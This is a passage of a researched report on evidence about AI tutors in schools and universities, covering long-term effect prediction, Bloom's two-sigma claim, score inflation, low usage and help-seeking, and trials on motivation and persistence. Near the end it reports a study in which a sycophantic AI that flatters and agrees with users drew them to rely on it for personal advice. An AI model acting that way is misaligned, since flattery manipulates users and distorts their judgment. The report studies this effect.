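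This result is encouraging, but long-term effects are harder to predict in a school trial. GAIN's early measures included employment itself, the outcome the researchers wanted to predict, whereas a maths score at 12 is a much less direct measure of income at 27. When Bernard and colleagues tried the method on nine long-running trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming in developing countries, it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 SD on average. That error is about as large as the average adult effect of the US education programmes in the earlier meta-analysis, 0.04 SD.

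Bernard and colleagues suggest that the estimates could still serve as a reasonable lower bound. This may be right for their programmes, since the effects they didn't measure were probably also positive. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI tutor, because an unmeasured effect on persistence or cooperation might be negative.

### What happens when the index omits a route

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the error caused by omitting a route. The error is the programme's remaining effect, after allowing for the early measures, multiplied by a factor that is close to zero when those measures nearly identify who was in the programme. When an AI tutor raises scores by 0.10 SD, the scores barely indicate who used it, so the factor is close to one and the index misses nearly the whole effect of the omitted route. In the last row of the first table, that is −0.015 SD, enough to reverse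 the verdict.

The trial data can't reveal this error because they don't include the later outcome, and the older dataset includes it only for people who never had the tutor. When Athey and colleagues drop the assumption that the whole effect passes through the early measures, the six-quarter data from Riverside are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

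A new kind of programme can also break the relationship between an early measure and the outcome it used to predict. In another example from Athey and colleagues, people who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, so clicks are a useful early measure. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in buying, so the old relationship would predict too many sales. Practice scores were also misleading for the open chat in Türkiye, which raised them by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% (Fan, 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*).

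Even an accurate test score can lead to an overestimate of an AI tutor's long-term benefit. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people who do well early often get further investments later, and that an index built on past data attributes the benefits of both to the early measure. For example, pupils with high maths scores may get places in advanced classes. If an AI tutor raises everyone's scores but the school has no more places, predictions based on the past link between scores and income will exaggerate the tutor's benefit.

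A test-only trial can get the sign of an AI tutor's effect on later outcomes wrong even if non-cognitive skills don't change. For example, 80 out of 100 pupils might finish school anyway and gain 0.15 SD from the tutor, while the 20 at risk of dropping out lose 0.05 SD. The average gain would be 0.11 SD, but graduation could fall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same pattern for a hypothetical online service and calls it the surrogate paradox. Researchers can check for it by reporting results separately for at-risk pupils if the trial is large enough.

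Adding a measure of N to the index would help, but the measure would still need the right weight. Rothstein thinks old records are a poor source of weights because family income affects both children's skills and their adult lives. He warns that such weights favour programmes that imitate wealthy families. He would prefer weights from trials that change one skill at a time, such as trials of academic tutoring for cognitive skills and of behavioural programmes for non-cognitive ones. This is a sensible idea, but the meta-analysis of 29 programmes shows that such weights are still imprecise.

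### Bloom's two sigmas

The calculations so far assume that the change in T is known. But T is meant to be a skill that matters later, and a test may measure only a small part of it.

The best-known example is a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. He claimed that one-to-one tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigmas", which would take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, promoted its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a 2023 talk titled "The Two Sigma Solution".

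In *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, published in Education Next, Paul von Hippel re-examined Bloom's evidence. Bloom had relied on small experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to ordinary whole-class teaching, tutoring or "mastery learning", which combined class teaching with extra feedback and testing. After three weeks, the tutored pupils did score about two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes.

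But the test covered only what the pupils had just studied. Anania and Burke chose probability and map-making because the pupils knew little about them, and large effects are easier to get when pupils start from almost nothing.

Tutored pupils who scored below 80% or 90% on a quiz also got corrections and a second quiz, which pupils in ordinary classes did not. According to Burke, this added about an hour of teaching a week. The mastery-learning group, which also had the feedback and retesting, scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes. If the two effects add up, tutoring itself accounts for about 0.9 SD.

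An effect of 0.9 SD is close to what other researchers found with similar tests. In a 1982 meta-analysis, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik reported that tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by researchers, but by only 0.27 SD on broader standardized tests. Kraft calculates that Bloom's effects were 8 to 20 times as large as the effects on standardized maths tests of more intensive tutoring that lasted a whole school year.

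The gap between kinds of test also appears in trials outside tutoring. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed 54 effects from 32 randomized trials in education. The average effect was about 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on tests researchers made for the trial. Most of these comparisons are between different studies, which may differ in other ways, but they also cite an analysis by Wolf and Harbatkin that found gaps of 0.24 to 0.32 SD within the same study.

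A single question can greatly change a trial's measured effect. Gilbert and Soland mention a trial in which dropping one question from the test cut the effect by 40%. In a vocabulary trial with an average effect of about 0.5 SD, the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 SD, although the programme reportedly hadn't taught that word directly. The risk of one question distorting the result is especially high in the AI tutor trials that used four or five questions.

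If Wolf and Harbatkin's gap applied to Medly, its gain of 0.33 SD on five questions would shrink to between 0.01 and 0.09 SD on an independent test, much closer to the Khanmigo result. This is a rough guess, because nobody gave the Medly pupils both kinds of test.

A narrow test can be as useful as a broad one. Suppose five of the 50 questions on a broad test are about fractions, and an AI tutor teaches pupils to answer one more of those five correctly. Their average might rise from 50% to 70% on a fractions test, but by only two points on the broad test. The fractions test is better for finding out whether the tutor taught fractions, and the broad test is better for predicting income, because old records link income to maths in general.

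Using a narrow result to predict later benefits also makes a tutor look safer than it is. With the illustrative weights and a narrow gain of 0.24 SD, N could apparently fall by 0.16 SD before the verdict changed. If the gain in general maths were really 0.10 SD, N could fall by only 0.067 SD.

### Fading gains and inflated scores

A test at the end of a programme measures the gain when it is largest. Kraft cites studies of high-performing Boston charter high schools that chose their pupils by lottery. Attending one had large effects on test scores, moderate effects on college entry and limited effects on college completion.

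Fade-out mainly affects the size of the result. If T and N fade at the same rate, as Hart and colleagues found for the first months after a programme, the result shrinks and its sign stays the same. But if only 18% of a test gain survives, a school that treats the end-of-trial gain as permanent will overestimate the benefit more than fivefold.

Scores can also rise more than knowledge does. In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they will distort both the number and the activity it is meant to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, has studied this problem in schools, where researchers call it score inflation.

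Scores can be inflated because a test covers only part of a subject. Suppose a maths course has 100 topics and its yearly test always covers the same 20. Pupils know half of the tested topics and half of the rest, so they score 50%. Their teacher then spends more time on the tested topics, until the pupils know 16 of those 20 but only 34 of the other 80, down from 40. Their score rises to 80%, although they still know 50 topics in total.

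A randomized trial protects against some of this, because if teachers coach every pupil for the district test, scores rise in both groups and the effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the AI tutor itself directs practice towards the test. This can happen without cheating, since a developer who uses test results to improve a product will tend to favour exercises that resemble the test. If districts start choosing AI tutors by their test gains, developers will have more incentive to do this, and trial results could become less informative just as schools begin to rely on them.

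None of the AI tutor trials has shown score inflation, but few could have detected it with a single test. Athey and colleagues note that using several tests reduces the problem of teaching to the test, because it is harder to raise scores on all of them without teaching the subject. For Khanmigo, the state test could serve as such a check.

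## Why do many pupils leave an AI tutor unused?

An AI tutor can't affect a pupil's maths or persistence unless she uses it, and many pupils don't. In two trials of an AI reading tutor, pupils spent a few minutes a week on it instead of the planned hour. Much of this is probably due to the adults in charge, who decide what happens in a session. But even when a school sets aside the time, a pupil who gets stuck has to ask for help, and children grow up with different ideas about whether they should.

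### A few minutes a week

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomized trials with 355 elementary pupils in the US, more than 80% of them economically disadvantaged. One district set aside time for the reading tutor in an after-school programme for grades 1 to 5, and the other did so during the school day for grades 1 to 3. Pupils were meant to use the tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week, for 14 to 31 weeks depending on the site. The software's provider says pupils usually start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week.

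The researchers randomly assigned pupils to use the software either alone or in groups of two to five with a human helper. In one district the helpers were after-school programme staff, and in the other they were middle-school pupils who did well in English. The helpers chatted with the children, fixed technical problems and encouraged them to keep going, but didn't teach reading.

| | After-school district | School-day district |
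|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the software | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average minutes a week, all pupils working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Average minutes in weeks when a pupil logged on | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Extra minutes a week with a human helper | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Extra stories read a week with a human helper | 0.20, on top of 0.28 | 0.92, on top of 1.14 |
| Effect of the helper on end-of-year reading score | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

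The averages of two to five minutes in the paper's abstract cover everyone who worked alone, including pupils who never logged on, although the abstract describes them as averages for pupils who used the software. In the school-day district, children who logged on in a given week spent almost 26 minutes on the software, close to the recommended amount. But the typical child logged on in only about four weeks of the whole programme.

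Sessions with a helper left pupils only 15 minutes for the software, half as much as pupils working alone, but pupils with a helper still used it more. This is decent evidence that a person's attention gets children to do more, although the one-minute rise in the after-school district could easily be due to chance. Helpers did not make children more likely to log on at all.

The effects on reading were slightly negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is unsurprising, because over the whole programme the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use in the after-school district and 98 minutes in the other. Every pupil had access to the AI tutor, so the trials can't show whether it teaches reading.

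Nobody knows why so many children never logged on. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the lead researcher, Carly Robinson, suggests that some may have found the software dull, or that teachers may have given them other things to do, which could have been just as good for them. The differences between schools point towards the adults. In the school-day district, pupils who worked alone averaged 18.3 minutes a week at one school and 3.2 at the other, with the same software and children of the same age. (The school with the higher figure had only 13 such pupils, so this is a hint and not much more.)

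Software can also annoy children. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (LA School Report), a mother in New Mexico describes her two children's experience with Amira, a popular AI reading tutor. When her daughter misread the word "usually", Amira spent time on its meaning, which the girl already knew. Her son refused to try Amira.

### The 5 percent problem

Low use was already a problem for older educational software. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examines how developers of this software report their results. In a Khan Academy study of 99 school districts, pupils who used the site for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week scored 0.26 SD higher, but only 4.7% of pupils did so. Studies of three other maths programmes, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD, again for the small share of pupils who used them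 as recommended.

If Khan Academy caused the whole 0.26 SD gain and the other pupils gained nothing, the average gain over all pupils would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012 SD. That is a fifth of the yearly gain in the Khanmigo trial. This average matters to a district that pays for every pupil.

The software probably didn't cause the whole 0.26 SD, either, since keen pupils practise more and would probably have improved more anyway. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores, but two pupils with the same score last year may not be equally keen this year. One study of Zearn, another maths programme, found that heavy users were more likely to believe they could improve at maths. The researchers concluded that Zearn had changed the pupils' beliefs, but Holt points out that pupils who already believed this may have practised more.

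Whether an AI tutor has a 5 percent problem depends partly on how much use researchers count as enough. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, an AI maths tutor used by 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped through text, a virtual whiteboard and speech. Half the pupils met the low threshold of two problems a week, but only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, about the same share as on Khan Academy.

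Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning. But Barshay notes that pupils' keenness could account for some of the difference, and teachers' choices could too. The district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling pupils, but some assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it. The difference could therefore overstate or understate the effect of Goblins. Pupils in the Khanmigo trial gained 0.08 SD in a year with about 11 hours of practice, so it would be surprising if a few problems a week produced a larger gain.

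Goblins did appear to reach English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Jing Liu, the University of Maryland researcher behind the study, thinks they liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Their real teacher had also set the problems, which may have mattered just as much. According to Holt, a Harvard study of DreamBox found that teachers' and schools' practices explained differences in use better than pupils' preferences did.

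Adults can therefore do a lot to make pupils log on, but that doesn't make pupils ask for help. In the Khanmigo trial, practice was part of a compulsory supervised lesson, and pupils still wrote to the AI tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low note that seeking help remained a choice, and suggest that pupils may prefer whatever is quickest at that moment, stick to their routines or actively avoid help.

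### How children learn to ask

The American sociologist Jessica Calarco spent three years watching children decide whether to ask their teachers for help. She followed one cohort from third to fifth grade in a suburban public school that she calls Maplewood, visiting at least twice a week for about three hours. Education Week (2011) reports that the sample was 56 white children, which let Calarco compare social classes without racial differences affecting the results. She defined middle-class families as those with at least one parent who had a four-year degree and a professional or white-collar job. Most working-class parents had a high-school diploma and a manual or service job.

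Calarco published the main findings in 2011 in the paper "I Need Help!", and Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, summarises them. Middle-class children called out, walked up to the teacher and even interrupted, and they got more help. Working-class children rarely asked, and when they did, they tended to hang back or sit with a hand raised, so they often waited longer.

*Help-Seekers and Silent Strugglers* (Calarco, 2014) describes an example from a fifth-grade maths test. Jesse, a working-class boy, was frowning at a question when his teacher stopped and asked if he was OK. She explained it briefly. He still didn't understand, but he said nothing and she moved on. Then Ellen, a middle-class girl, put up her hand about the same question and got the same brief answer. Ellen immediately asked another question, and the teacher squatted beside her and talked her through the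 problem. Jesse later told Calarco that he hadn't understood and that Ellen was smart.

In another class, two working-class pupils named Sadie and Carter argued in whispers about what a worksheet wanted them to do. Their teacher was walking around the room, but they never asked her. When time ran out, she told them they needed to work better together.

Calarco traces these habits to the children's parents, because middle-class and working-class families taught opposite norms about asking for help. One middle-class mother taught her children that "the answer's always no until you ask". A working-class father told his high-achieving daughter not to ask about a confusing comment on her report card, because the teacher probably wouldn't be happy about it. The working-class children were wrong about how their teachers would react, since Calarco never saw a teacher tell off a pupil for asking.

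The teachers were short of time and helped the children who kept asking, though they didn't intend to favour anyone. When they openly offered help, or walked around looking for signs that pupils were struggling, working-class pupils became more willing to ask for help.

This is a persuasive account of how a small difference in manners can lead to a difference in teaching. But it comes from one school with few poor families, and Calarco acknowledges that a study like hers can't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The study also can't show how much the extra help contributed to the middle-class pupils' better work, because they had other advantages too.

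Asking for help isn't always good, either. In an article printed alongside Calarco's, the journalist Sarah Sparks describes a study of high-school pupils who used a geometry tutoring program. Those who clicked through the hints to get the answer learned less. Pupils who knew little about a question learned more when they avoided the hints and tried and failed several times. So when working-class parents tell their children to work things out for themselves, the advice has some merit.

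If Calarco is right, an AI tutor that waits for questions will mostly help pupils like Ellen. She would keep typing until she understood, while Jesse would read one hint and guess. Sal Khan makes a similar point in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compares Khanmigo to a person who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to come over: "Some will; most won't."

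### A tutor that nobody can annoy

The same observations could also support the opposite prediction. Sadie told Calarco that pupils with a question should skip it rather than "bug the teacher". An AI tutor doesn't get annoyed, and classmates don't hear the question. It can also answer Ellen and Jesse at the same time. In the classroom, Ellen's second question took up time that the teacher might have spent on Jesse. With an AI tutor, she may still learn more than he does, but her questions don't reduce the help available to him.

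The right prediction depends on why a pupil stays quiet. A private AI tutor should help a pupil who is afraid of looking stupid or irritating an adult. It does nothing for one who thinks, as one child told Calarco, that getting help means she isn't learning. It does little for a pupil who can't put her confusion into words. Khan says a chatbot doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in knowledge that stop pupils from asking a good question.

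Many researchers expect students to ask for more help when they can do it in private. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), a study in vocational education, argues that weaker and shyer students would ask more if they didn't feel judged. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) cites earlier work in which computer science students who were introverted or afraid of asking other people especially valued getting help without asking in public. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), an experiment on how students react to a tutor they believe to be human or AI, recommends AI tutors as a lower-pressure option, partly because earlier research found that fear of seeming incompetent stops students from asking. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that students who get an AI tutor ask for more help.

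*Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026) describes a university course that came closer to a test by letting students do an interview exercise with either a chatbot or a teacher. In a survey of those who chose the chatbot, six answers gave lower stress as the reason. One student said asking the chatbot was more comfortable than asking a teacher. Others were just curious or wanted to help develop the tool. The survey left out the students who chose the teacher, and we don't know whether the nervous students who chose the chatbot would have asked a teacher fewer questions.

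Embarrassment is an obstacle for some students, at least at university, but there is no comparable evidence for schoolchildren. Pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored Khanmigo, although it is about as private and patient as a tutor can be, which suggests that embarrassment wasn't their main reason for not asking. However, the researchers didn't record how often the same pupils asked their teachers. If pupils without the chat would have asked a teacher in only 5% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, asking Khanmigo in 17% of them would be a big improvement.

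Age may also matter. Sparks reports that the fear of looking foolish in front of classmates grows as children move from elementary to middle and high school. A private AI tutor might therefore do more for a fourteen-year-old than for the first-graders in the reading trials, who may have needed someone to remind them to log on.

### Do AI tutors widen the gap?

Some writers expect AI tutors to help mainly pupils who can direct their own learning. In Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*, a tutoring expert recalls predicting in 2023 that AI could be transformative for motivated children but "mere meh" for the unmotivated.

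The gap in results between stronger and weaker pupils can grow because stronger pupils use an AI tutor more or because they gain more when they use it. Suppose 80% of the stronger half of a class use the tutor, 40% of the weaker half do, and each user gains 0.10 SD. The stronger half gains 0.08 SD on average and the weaker half 0.04 SD, so the gap grows by 0.04 SD. If each weaker user gained 0.20 SD instead, both halves would gain 0.08 SD and the gap would stay the same. Data on use alone therefore can't show whether the tutor widens the gap.

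The reading trials do have data on use. In *The Role of Human Support in Student Engagement with AI Tutoring Platforms* (2026), a set of conference slides, Robinson and colleagues looked at pupils who worked alone and compared those who ever used the software with those who never did.

| | After-school: used it | After-school: never used it | School-day: used it | School-day: never used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
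| Reading score at the start of the year | +0.38 SD | −0.35 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.09 SD |
| Pupils with disabilities | 9% | 21% | 11% | 35% |
| Economically disadvantaged | 86% | 97% | 89% | 82% |

In both districts, pupils who used the tutor were better readers than those who didn't, and less likely to have a disability. The difference in reading was large in the after-school district and modest in the other. Users came from better-off families than non-users in one district and from slightly worse-off families in the other, but almost all the pupils were disadvantaged, so the trials were poorly suited to detecting an effect of income. The researchers also note that adults may have decided that the software didn't suit some pupils with disabilities, in which case those pupils' non-use wouldn't reflect a lack of initiative.

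Studies of other software give mixed results on which pupils use it. Holt's article in Education Next cites a study of Zearn in Washington, DC, in which heavy users were more likely to come from high-income areas. It also cites the 99-district Khan Academy study, which found no particular pattern across groups. Oreopoulos and Low report that when families have to sign up for extra educational help, advantaged families are more likely to do so. Goblins reached some of the pupils whom other software misses, perhaps because teachers handed out the work.

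There is less evidence on which pupils gain more, and the results conflict. Weaker pupils seem to learn less per hour of Khan Academy practice, and stronger pupils gained more in the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini. But in the Taiwanese Python course, better-chosen exercises helped mostly the beginners, so good design can favour pupils who start out behind.

The most relevant trial result on family background comes from a randomized trial of 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university, where some classes got an AI tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the trial's abstract, which reports lower grades with the tutor and larger estimated losses among first-generation students, those whose parents didn't go to college. This supports the worry about a widening gap, but the gap grew because first-generation students lost more,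 not because other students gained. Undergraduates have also already got into university, and they manage much more of their own time than eleven-year-olds do.

Most of these comparisons sort pupils by test scores or family background, while the prediction is about self-direction. Self-direction overlaps with both, but a strong reader may still do nothing without an adult nearby. None of these trials measured how readily pupils asked for help before they got the AI tutor and then compared the gains of those who asked readily with those of pupils who didn't.

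## What does AI in education do to motivation, confidence and persistence?

Some experiments have measured motivation, confidence or effort as well as test scores, with mixed results. Pupils in Türkiye found their courses a little less interesting when their teachers had an AI assistant. College students in Massachusetts felt more engaged when they could use AI, and adults in an online experiment gave up more often after losing access to a chatbot. Hardly any of this evidence concerns schoolchildren with an AI tutor, and most of the experiments lasted a semester or less.

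### An AI assistant for teachers

The largest school trial with a direct measure of motivation tested a tool for teachers, not an AI tutor. In a ten-week trial in spring 2025, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, 2026) randomly assigned teachers in a Turkish chain of middle and high schools either to get an assistant built on GPT-4o or to teach as usual. According to Walker and colleagues, nobody told the pupils that their teachers had the assistant. The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, puts the sample at 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools.

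Pupils rated how enjoyable, interesting and important their courses were, as a measure of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower among pupils whose teachers had the AI assistant, enough to move the middle pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Average scores on external exams did not change detectably.

A school that looked only at the exams would have concluded that the assistant did no harm. With the illustrative weights from the two-skill example, a lasting fall of 0.11 SD in motivation would cancel a test gain of 0.165 SD, about twice the gain in the second year of the Khanmigo trial. But a course rating after ten weeks doesn't show a lasting change in motivation, and the pupils might have recovered their interest by the next term.

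In *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, Pedro (2026) notes that exam scores were already very high in both groups, which left little room for a difference to show. The clearest difference appeared among pupils of weaker teachers, meaning those whose pupils had lower marks before the experiment. With the assistant, these pupils scored 0.129 SD lower on the exams and were 0.183 SD less confident. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm.

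Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, exercises and exams, and the median conversation contained two prompts. Sungu suspects that teachers who rely on such material lose their "personal voice" and that their lessons become more uniform and a bit more boring. Weaker teachers may also be more likely to use what the AI writes without changing it. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. They neither observed lessons nor analysed the materials (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*).

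Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial probably understates the difference between teaching with AI and teaching without it. The trial also shows that teachers' opinions are a poor substitute for asking pupils. On average, teachers didn't change their minds about whether AI helps or harms students, even though their pupils had become less interested.

We can't tell from this whether an AI tutor would have the same effect. A pupil working with one gets even less of the teacher's own voice, but she also gets replies to her questions, which a worksheet can't give.

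### The Maryland experiment

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports the trial, in which Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. This is the trial of 2,379 undergraduates in which first-generation students had the largest estimated losses. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor chose.

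The researchers compared sections of the same course with and without the assistant. In the sections that had it:

- final grades were 0.37 SD lower
- students viewed fewer pages on the course website (−0.37 SD) and were active there on fewer days (−0.51 SD)
- recorded participation, such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower

These effects are very large, and it is hard to believe that the assistant caused them. Only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and Bartanen notes that about 40% of those users had a single session. If the whole effect on grades came from the users, their grades would have to be about 2.5 SD lower (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD, which is implausible.

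So if the effects are real, most of them must have reached students some other way. Instructors with the assistant may have set fewer online tasks, for example, which would lower recorded participation even among students who ignored the AI. The effects could also be due to chance. Randomizing 30 instructors leaves more room for chance than randomizing 2,379 students, because one strict marker can lower the grades of a whole class. The researchers reduced this risk by randomizing within groups of the same or similar courses, but they couldn't remove it. Their estimate for grades across all courses, −0.29 SD, is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

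The assistant also did little tutoring. Instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer, but only two had it set that way at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% concerned practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is holding off on a wider release. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The trial is good evidence that students may ignore an assistant they aren't required to use, but weak evidence that an AI tutor makes students disengage.

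### Two classes in Massachusetts

A smaller study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had much more positive results. Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same economics course back to back, with the same lectures, assignments and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in the afternoon section to use tools such as ChatGPT, gave them guidance on using AI and required them to disclose it. The 28 students in the morning section could not use AI and got other study advice instead.

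UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. But students in the AI section participated more in class activities, reported more confidence and said they spent less time on homework and exam preparation. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, by Rojas, also lists better scores on in-class quizzes and higher reported attendance.

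With classes this small, a gap in exam scores would need to be about 0.5 SD to reach statistical significance. A gain as large as Khanmigo's, or a similar loss, could easily have gone undetected. The students also weren't assigned at random. Rojas gave AI to the afternoon section because afternoon sections usually do slightly worse, which guards against one bias but leaves others. For example, the afternoon students always heard a lecture that he had already given that day.

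They also rated his preparation and use of class time more highly, although he taught both sections. It's hard to tell from a survey whether he taught better with AI in the classroom or whether students who liked the policy gave him higher ratings for everything.

### Secondary pupils with chatbots

In *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) set out to raise motivation. They randomly assigned 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 to one of three versions of a GPT-4o chatbot for studying physics or English. One version added prompts about why the topic was useful, another added prompts about learning strategies, and the third was standard ChatGPT.

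Neither kind of prompt significantly improved pupils' interest, effort, use of learning strategies or knowledge. Pupils who got the strategy prompts saw the material as less relevant. Each group had only about 80 pupils, so the study could have missed modest benefits. It suggests that adding a few motivating messages to a chatbot won't do much to motivate bored thirteen-year-olds. It can't show how the chatbot itself affected motivation, because every pupil had one.

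In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) measured pupils' behavior rather than their feelings. In a randomized trial with 2,440 secondary pupils, a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share who completed a learning module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic chatbot lowered it by 5.0 points. Being offered the tailored version also raised scores on an immediate test by 0.06 SD. A chatbot's design can therefore determine whether it raises or lowers completion. Finishing the module does not necessarily mean that pupils became more persistent in other lessons.

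*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, from an introductory university marketing course, reports no significant effect on interest in the course, academic performance or self-efficacy (students' belief that they can succeed at a task). In Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, 334 university students prepared for an exam with paid incentives. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD and did not reduce reading effort. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first, which counts against the common idea that a tutor must make students struggle before it helps.

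### Giving up after the AI is gone

A good way to test whether AI help weakens persistence is to take the help away and watch what people do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that did this with American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot every problem and solution, so a user could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to work on alone.

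People could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and didn't affect their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The other two experiments worked in a similar way.

| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test at the start | 585 | 10% | 7% | 71% | 77% |
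| Reading comprehension | 168 | 8% | 1% | 76% | 89% |

The first row overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group. The researchers acknowledge this and fixed it in the next experiment by testing everyone's ability before the AI appeared. The gap in skipping then shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in solved problems also shrank but remained statistically significant. The reading experiment found a clearer difference in skipping, though with fewer people.

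Skipping may also partly reflect skill. People who had just worked through a dozen fraction problems alone had more practice than people who had copied the answers, and people who know how to start a problem are less likely to skip it. If so, the AI group gave up more because it had learned less, not because it had lost patience. Both would be bad results, but a test alone would detect the lack of learning.

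How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, slightly fewer than people who never had the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the opening test. The pattern fits the experiment in Türkiye, in which an open chatbot lowered later exam results and a restricted tutor did not.

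These results are weak evidence about pupils who use a tutor such as Khanmigo, which withholds answers. The adults earned about three dollars for roughly 15 minutes and had little reason to care about fractions. The researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over a year of daily use. Still, the method is good, and a school trial could copy it by giving all pupils a few hard problems without AI and recording how long they keep trying.

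### Do students turn less to other people?

An AI tutor could also change whom pupils go to when they are stuck. The evidence is mostly from surveys of university students. In the Maryland trial, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users to say they asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages. But students chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

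Students seem to find AI easier to approach than teaching staff. Sajja and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI-powered learning assistants in engineering higher education* (2026), found that nearly half of the engineering students they surveyed were more comfortable using the AI tool than asking instructors or teaching assistants. This gives students who used to ask nobody a source of help, but students who used to visit a teaching assistant may lose a useful relationship. The survey can't distinguish between these two groups.

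AI Hub for Education's *Outcomes* (2026), a Stanford list of research on social and emotional outcomes, summarizes several newer studies on the same point. In one, engineering students saw the greatest benefit of chatbots as relief from the frustration of feeling incompetent, and the weakest as feeling connected to other people. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic AI, one that flatters its users and agrees with them, became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This result is worrying, but it concerns personal advice from a flattering chatbot rather than tutoring.

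In an experiment by Walker and colleagues, 22 programmers at a US university did programming tasks with either an AI coding tool or a human partner, then repeated the tasks alone about a week later. The AI reduced their workload, but working with a person was a more positive emotional experience, and performance fell more after working with the AI. With only 22 participants, this is only weak evidence.

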